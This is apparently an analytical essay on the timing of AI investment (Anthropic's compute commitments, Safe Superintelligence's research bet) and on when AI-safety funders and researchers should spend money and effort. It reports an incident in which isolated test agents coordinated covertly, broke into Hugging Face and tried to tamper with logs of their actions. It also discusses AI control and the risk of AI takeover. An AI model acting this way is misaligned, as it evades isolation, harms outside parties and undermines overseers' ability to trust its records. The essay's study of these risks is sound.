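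Leading developers' training runs may already be near the length limit. Runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach nine months around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the limit is 4.6 months, and the trend passed it in about mid-2025. Longer runs have supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at its old rate.

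### Why developers don't simply wait

Chips improve whether or not any one laboratory buys them this year, but better methods come from experiments. If every laboratory waited for better methods, few would be developed. Waiting makes more sense for a company that can use others' discoveries than for one that makes many itself. A laboratory also learns from a large training run which improvements from small tests still work at full size.

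The calculation covers only when the job finishes, but a company can sell smaller models in the meantime. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, a month without a competitive model would put more than $5 billion of revenue at risk, and customers who left might not come back.

The formula also counts the full price of the chips against one training run. The company can reuse them for the next model or to serve customers, which weakens the case for waiting, but the chips do lose value. If new chips keep improving 1.35-fold a year, after four years new ones will do the same work for about 30 percent of the price, and a company in the last year of a five-year lease at a fixed price will be paying more than three times the going rate. A shortage can reverse this for a while, as in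 2026, when rental prices rose.

Renting avoids the problem only if somebody has a great many chips to spare. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that a developer who rents should wait as long as possible, then run the job briefly on a great many chips just before the deadline. Anthropic says in its filing that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent in the third quarter, largely for this reason. Four percent of $17 billion is $680 million, so not having ordered earlier may have cost the company several hundred million dollars in three months.

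Developers have to order capacity years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic has signed for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. A developer can choose its training recipe as late as the week before a run, but it has to decide how much electricity and floor space it will need long before it knows the recipe.

### The value of deciding later

In finance, an option is the right to buy something later without having to. A developer that hasn't yet ordered its chips for 2029 has something similar, because it can watch how the field develops and then buy chips, hire researchers or do neither. It loses that flexibility if it signs a contract it can't cancel.

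Suppose a developer can order chips now for $100 billion or decide in a year and pay more. If known methods are enough, it will need the chips. If a discovery is missing, it won't, and it could recover only $40 billion of the price. Suppose also that within a year it will know which is true. Ordering now is better if

p × premium > (1 − p) × loss

where p is the chance that the developer will need the chips, the premium is the extra cost of ordering late, and the loss is $60 billion. Any profit lost because the chips arrive late belongs in the premium too.

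| Chance that the developer will need the chips | Premium above which it should order now |
|---|---|
| 50% | $60 billion |
| 80% | $15 billion |
| 90% | $6.7 billion |

Two managers facing the same prices can therefore reasonably make opposite choices. One who is 90 percent sure about scaling should order now rather than pay even a modest premium to wait, while one who thinks the odds are even should pay 50 percent more to wait.

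The example's weak point is its assumption that a year will settle the matter. Another year of rising benchmark scores would do little to show whether Sutskever's view or Amodei's is correct. A developer that would order the chips next year anyway gains nothing by waiting and pays the premium for the delay. Waiting is most valuable when an informative result is due soon, such as the first test of whether a much larger model can learn an unfamiliar job.

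Developers can also pay for partial flexibility. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24 percent, are subject to conditions or termination rights. Reserving a turbine or a grid connection provides much the same flexibility.

### Chips, researchers or imitation

A developer can spend its next dollar on chips and data centres, on research staff and experiments, or on copying what others have found. The value of each depends on the bottleneck:

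| Spending | If known methods are enough | If a discovery is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Closes the gap directly | Pays for experiments and serves customers, but can't supply the idea |
| Research staff and experiments | Reduces the compute needed | May find the idea, with no reliable date |
| Following others | Saves money but leaves the company behind | Costs little until someone makes the discovery, then depends on how fast it spreads |

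Chips can also run AI systems that do research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On that reading, Anthropic is buying research labour as well as training compute when it buys chips, and the investment could pay off even if transformative AI needs several new ideas. The investment would do badly if even extensive testing didn't turn up a missing idea, or if a new method let a rival with few chips catch up.

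Research spending is easier to reverse than spending on data centres. A developer can abandon a failed line of research within weeks and reassign its researchers, but it may owe rent on a data centre for twenty years. So a developer that doesn't know which bottleneck it faces can reasonably fund some research at once while it delays large purchases.

Following the frontier looks good under the wait calculation. If each year efficiency triples and chips improve 1.35-fold, a model of the same ability costs 56 percent less to train after seven months, which is about how far Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier. This saving assumes the follower can get the new methods. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run.

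Training on a leader's outputs can be cheap. Developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models learn only part of what the large one can do. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent. Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves, so a follower's plan depends on its competitors' decisions.

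Followers also reduce the reward for leading, because a leader that pays for a discovery may have only a few months to charge a high price for it. 赵 reports in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* that the price of Anthropic's tokens had fallen to a record low in the autumn of 2026, while open models were taking a growing share of the market. Nolan puts the effect of price cuts and discounts on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $600 million.

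### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments in early November 2026, mostly for compute and infrastructure. An amended filing a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of additional compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

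Customers have promised Anthropic much less than it has promised to pay for compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that the company owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion in future business. Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending, which would shift some of the risk to customers.

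Anthropic could still win this bet if scaling isn't enough for transformative AI. Sutskever himself thinks companies could earn enormous revenue without getting there, and that revenue would pay for the chips. The commitments are more directly a bet that demand will keep growing. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in $289 billion over 17 quarters, against $451.6 billion of commitments. That would leave a shortfall of about $163 billion before paying any staff, which is more than the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit that Nolan reports the company had available.

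Revenue wouldn't have to grow very fast to avoid this. Growth of about 5 percent a quarter would cover the commitments through 2030, though not staff costs. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter. The company could also cancel some contracts or sell more shares. The bet is therefore less extreme than it looks from the headline figure, but a few bad years early on would be hard to survive.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. The company loses customers to competitors if it arranges too little, and could be unable to pay if it arranges too much. EconoTimes reports that he plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, so that Anthropic could still meet its obligations if demand disappointed. Planning this cautiously preserves some flexibility but will often leave a company short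 of capacity when demand is strong, which would help explain the expensive short-term contracts of 2026.

If the bet failed, Anthropic wouldn't bear the whole loss. In the chip financing described earlier, lenders release money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and the equipment is their collateral. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and would then owe the protected lenders at most a reported $29 billion, according to Epoch AI. The collateral is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI had fallen everywhere and many other companies were selling chips too. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) links the fall in the shares of companies that rent out compute, such as CoreWeave, to the tens of billions of dollars they borrowed assuming demand would keep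 growing extremely fast.

### Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has made nearly the opposite bet. It is looking for a better way for machines to learn, and has raised about a three-hundredth of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Sutskever told Patel that the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in fundraising, because other companies use so much of their compute to serve customers.

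If known methods turn out to be enough, companies with more chips could reach transformative AI first. The investors could then lose their $3 billion and the researchers several years of work, but the company wouldn't owe anyone else hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if Sutskever is right that a discovery is missing, the company could fail because another team might make it first. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of getting there first, the bet would break even with success worth $30 billion, a small sum beside the $900.9 billion that Anthropic alone expects to spend. A research bet can therefore be worth making even when it will probably fail, whereas Anthropic's commitments make sense only if they are very likely to work out.

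If Safe Superintelligence found a new method that needed a lot of compute, it might struggle to get enough. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so the company's $3 billion would pay for about 8 percent of one, and other companies have reserved much of the capacity due in the next few years. Safe Superintelligence would have to keep the method secret for long enough to raise money and find chips, and rivals might copy it quickly. DeepSeek essentially replicated OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months. If Safe Superintelligence couldn't keep the secret that long, it might earn more by selling the method to a company like Anthropic, which could assign chips to the method within days.

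## When should people working for a safe outcome spend their effort?

A developer that invests at the wrong time loses money but can often try again. People working on safety have to finish much of their work before transformative AI arrives, and nobody knows whether it is two years away or twenty.

### Preparing for an early arrival

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt argued that people should put more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability of that alone would justify. If it arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so an extra year of work adds more. People today can also see more clearly what an early arrival would require.

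With logarithmic returns, one more year of work raises the chance of success in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total effort by the time AI arrives. If p is the chance of a given arrival date, then

value of one more year of work ∝ p / r

Take two possible dates, with invented figures:

| | Arrival in 2 years | Arrival in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 30% | 70% |
| Total effort by then (researcher-years) | 5,000 | 60,000 |
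| p / r, in millionths | 60 | 11.7 |

A year of work that is useful only if transformative AI arrives early is worth about five times as much as a year of work that is useful only if it arrives late. The work for an early arrival is worth more as long as the chance of an early arrival is above about 8 percent.

Other assumptions weaken or reverse the result. The logarithmic rule supposes that 5,000 researcher-years might be enough. If any solution takes at least 10,000, the early case is hopeless even with the extra year, and only work for the late case has any value. The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort, early work would be only 1.5 times as valuable as late work, and with constant returns late work would be 2.3 times as valuable as early work. Spending this year training others also does more good than preparing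 for the early case if the training leads to more than about five extra years of useful work before year 12.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, counting the next 20 years as early and the 50 after that as late. By their median estimates, the early case was about a fifth as likely as the late one, but the late case would receive ten times as much work, and work on the early case would be 1.5 times as well aimed. Together these make work on the early case 3.3 times as valuable (0.22 × 10 × 1.5). In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable. The colleagues' estimates varied enough to change the answer, and those for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30.

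He also suspected that people avoid preparing for an early arrival because they will probably look foolish. If AI turns out to be decades away, twenty years spent preparing for it to come early will seem wasted, even if it was a good bet at the time.

### A spending schedule from 2022

Funders can spend now, in case AI arrives soon, or invest and pay for more research later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models this trade-off, as does Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In Cook and Corlouer's model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and each year can invest, pay for research, or pay for influence over how people develop AI. Research and influence accumulate, lose some of their value over time, and together make up "preparedness". As preparedness grows, the chance of success rises slowly at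 first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. The actual rate was at most 3 percent. The 35 percent rate applied if the problem was hard and the median arrival date was 2030. With a median of 2050, the best rate for the same problem fell to around 5 or 6 percent.

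The arrival date therefore matters a great deal, but so does the S-shaped curve. A funder who can reach the steep part before AGI arrives should spend quickly to get there. A funder who can't may do better to save in case AGI comes late. Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes much more expensive as competitors enter, which favours spending early. But they also estimated that doubling a year's research spending adds only 23 percent to that year's progress, which favours spreading the money out.

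The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to spending as little as five minutes on some of them. More than half of the wealth counted in the estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks later. The model leaves out the risk that a donor's fortune disappears, and that risk is a good reason to spend sooner.

In the model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, spending peaks after the likeliest year for AGI. A reader asked in a comment whether this discredited the model. The result is less absurd than it sounds, because the likeliest single year can come well before the median. In early 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's likeliest year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then.

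### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad timelines*, Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to argue that people shouldn't plan for a single date. Kokotajlo gives a 28 percent chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after, and 24 percent later than that. Someone who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038.

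Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem, planning mainly for an early arrival instead of just guarding against one. They may neglect projects that take five years or more to have an effect, such as starting a research field, training students or writing a book. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. A book takes about five years to have much influence, so it keeps roughly 80 percent of the value it would have if transformative AI could not arrive first. If someone's best option before considering AI's arrival would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time once they take that into account.

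The calculation is sensitive to the forecast. Ord wrote in March 2026, months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. Someone who now gives an even chance of transformative AI within five years should value the book at half its full value, not 80 percent. Ord also accepts that direct safety work is worth more now because few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

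If transformative AI arrives late, the world would also be different. By 2035, other companies might lead the field and other people would be in government. Ord therefore advises people preparing for that case to avoid plans that depend on today's leaders, and to avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years. No one person has to prepare for every date, so Ord's advice is mainly for funders and career advisers, who can make sure that somebody is preparing for each.

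### When AI can do the safety research

These plans mostly assume that people do the work. If AI instead does the equivalent of 500,000 researcher-years of safety research shortly before transformative AI arrives, total effort in the earlier example becomes 505,000 researcher-years for arrival in 2 years, or 560,000 for arrival in 12. A year of human work on the early case is then worth about a hundredth as much as before, and a year on the late case is worth twice as much as a year on the early case.

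This applies only to work that AI can do in people's place. Work that has to happen before AI can start, or that people have to do before they can use the AI's results, becomes more valuable when AI labour is plentiful.

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Coefficient Giving, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in February 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI for safety research. The plan depends on a period, preferably of at least six months, when AI is very useful for safety research but people can still control it. Cotra said the plan could fail in several ways. For example, AI might become extremely good at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else. It already helped her friends in technical safety research, which resembles ordinary AI research, much more than it helped her with strategy and grants. But she thought the most likely failure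 was that companies wouldn't use enough of their AI for safety. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 excellent researchers might use the equivalent of only 100 for safety.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do safety research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. They also describe an incident that shows why people would need to check the results. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

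Checking AI's work could become the bottleneck. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers spend all their time checking, and each hour of an artificial researcher's work takes three minutes to check. They can keep up with 20,000 artificial researchers, and adding more would not increase the amount of usable research. An equally reliable check that takes 90 seconds would double that amount. Better ways to check are therefore worth developing before AI labour becomes cheap. The alternative is to check less, and Cotra warned that this could mean handing AI systems the power to take over.

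### What has to come first

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers which problems people can leave to a superintelligent AI that shares their aims. It lists four reasons not to wait: some problems arise before such AI exists, some opportunities close early, early decisions set precedents, and some solutions take a long time to work.

Setting the research agenda is a good example of work to do early. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and "make sure the model is honest" isn't one. Somebody has to turn that goal into tasks with scores we can trust. If the score is wrong, a huge artificial workforce will get very good at something we didn't intend.

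Evaluation also has to come early, because funders can't increase their spending at the right moment if they don't recognize it. Cook and Corlouer's model includes a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. Their measure of success rose by 36 percent with a six-month alarm in which the funder spent 10 percent of its money, and by 56 percent with a year-long alarm in which it spent 20 percent. The alarm happens automatically in the model, but in practice someone has to build tests that provide the warning. Cotra led about $25 million in grants for tests of AI agents, partly for this purpose.

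Institutions change even more slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and they want governments to start now on emergency plans and on ways to verify agreements to slow AI. AI might soon be able to draft a treaty between the United States and China, but Cotra expects that politicians would take years to get used to the idea of one. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment also take a long time to build, and AI that is good at design may not help much with manufacturing.

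The case for training people is more mixed. A student who starts a doctorate today may graduate into a world where AI does most of the experiments. But people will still have to choose problems, check results and advise governments, and the experience they need takes years to gain. Organisations need practice too. At Cotra's foundation, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and several layers of managers approved it. She doubted that this process could handle a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. A foundation could design and rehearse a better process now.

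Large, divisible jobs with results that are easy to check can mostly wait, such as writing thousands of variations of a test or repeating an experiment on many models. A small trial of such a job is often still worth doing now, because it shows whether the method works and whether AI can take over the rest. Cotra wants funders and the groups they support to keep testing whether AI can do this work, and to pay for much more of any work it turns out to do well. Detailed studies of current systems risk becoming obsolete if AGI is far off. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050.

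### Should funders save their money for AI labour?

More than 80 percent of the grant money at Cotra's foundation paid people's salaries, but she thought that most of it might go to AI labour within a few years. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson went further in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast about unfinished research. They made the case that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it, because investments in AI could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then and AI workers would spare them the difficulty of hiring people quickly.

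Money saved for later could buy far more research. At $250,000 per researcher-year, $1 billion pays for 4,000 researcher-years today. If the money grows tenfold and AI cuts the cost of the same work to a tenth, it will pay for the equivalent of 400,000.

In August, the charitable funding platform Manifund published *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund proposed 30 to 50 percent. Leaving aside investment growth, MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.5 percent a year and Manifund's to 10 to 18 percent. Cook and Corlouer's model supported spending 25 to 35 percent a year for a median arrival date of 2030, but it barely accounts for the possibility that AI will speed up safety research.

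Manifund's main argument is that other donors' investments will grow too. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of that year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the fortunes of future donors, who also hold AI shares, will have too. The $10 billion would then be 1 percent of annual funding of a trillion dollars.

That comparison treats each year as having its own opportunities. This is right for some opportunities, such as elections, which money can't affect once they are over. But a large set of safety experiments only need to be finished in time, no matter who does them or when. For those, the 400,000 researcher-years would contribute a hundred times as much as the 4,000, even if other donors funded so much work that both were a small part of the total.

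Manifund also objects that people may already have lost control by the time MacAskill wants to spend the money. He and Davidson don't regard AGI as a deadline for spending. But if safety has to be in place before AGI, money left over afterwards can't help with that. It could still help with later problems, such as widening access to AI advice, so whether a donor treats AGI as a deadline depends partly on which problem the donor hopes to solve.

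The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. By Manifund's account, MacAskill thinks the best use of money is often to spend it now on making later giving faster and more effective, and that there is room to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year this way. Manifund thinks there is room for much more, because new organisations need time to find useful work and earn trust. Manifund has a financial interest in this view, since it suggested, among other things, giving $100 million to its own grant programme. But organisations do take years to build, and MacAskill himself worries that learning to spend well may depend on real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up.

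Waiting also assumes that AI labour will be for sale. Cotra warned that a leading company might keep its best models to itself, or that computing power might become too expensive during an intelligence explosion. A foundation can partly insure against high prices by buying shares in chipmakers, or by buying chips and renting them out until it needs them, but neither investment gives it access to a model that the company refuses to sell.

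AI shares are a worse way to save for the possibility that transformative AI arrives late. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Several major safety funders probably have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would reduce their funds at the same time. Another respondent suggested that this may not matter much, because money would be worth less to safety if AI stalled. That seems right for money meant to buy AI labour, but a stall would also leave more years in which people have to do the research and need salaries. A foundation could sensibly hold AI shares to pay for AI labour and safer investments to pay for salaries.

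Many funders have chosen to spend sooner. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* argued for this in December 2025, predicting that donations would go much further over the next few months than in a few years, when Anthropic's staff would be giving too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the coming money at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* called for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, which would give later donors something to fund.

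The foundation is reasoning similarly in global health. Reid (2026) explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the foundation was speeding up its giving because it expected other donors to arrive and wanted to create opportunities that could absorb their money. This is only weak evidence about how useful AI labour will be, but it shows that a large funder takes the prospect of crowding seriously.

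Small donors have less reason to wait, as MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge. Someone with $10,000 to give is unlikely to run out of good opportunities this year.

### Is safety limited by research or by engineering?

How much effort to save for later also depends on the kind of work safety requires. Some of it is engineering, such as monitoring what models do, restricting their access and testing them before release. People know roughly how to do these things, and Cotra was fairly optimistic that with such controls, people could get useful work out of early AI systems even if the systems' aims weren't entirely trustworthy. But making sure that a system far more capable than people has the right aims may require ideas that nobody has had yet.

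If engineering is enough, much of the work can be divided into parts and left until AI labour is cheap. Safety researchers should spend the time before then securing access to models and computing power, and developing reliable ways to check the results. A company's promise to assign a fixed share of its AI labour to safety could be worth more than another year of experiments.

If safety needs several insights that build on each other, waiting for better tools is much riskier. Suppose it needs four, and a small group finds one in the next two years. If AI can then find each of the other three in three months, it will finish in nine months instead of twelve. The three months saved could decide the outcome if AI stays controllable for only ten. Running more copies of the AI might not save the same time, because Cotra expects that they would still have to find the insights one after another.

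The best schedule also depends on what transformative AI itself requires:

| | Transformative AI needs only engineering | Transformative AI needs a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is mostly engineering | Build safeguards on current models and leave the bulk of the work to AI labour | Train people and keep money ready, then adapt the safeguards to the new method |
| Safety needs discoveries | Start looking for them immediately | Start now, with ideas that don't depend on one design |

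The bottom-left combination is the most dangerous, because developers can roughly plan their progress and safety researchers can't. Saving money for AI labour helps in that case only if AI is good at finding new ideas, and the TasteVal experiments found little sign that either AI or people are. A slowdown would help more directly. If AI were about to go from automating its own research to vastly exceeding people within a year, Cotra would want to stretch that transition to ten years or longer.
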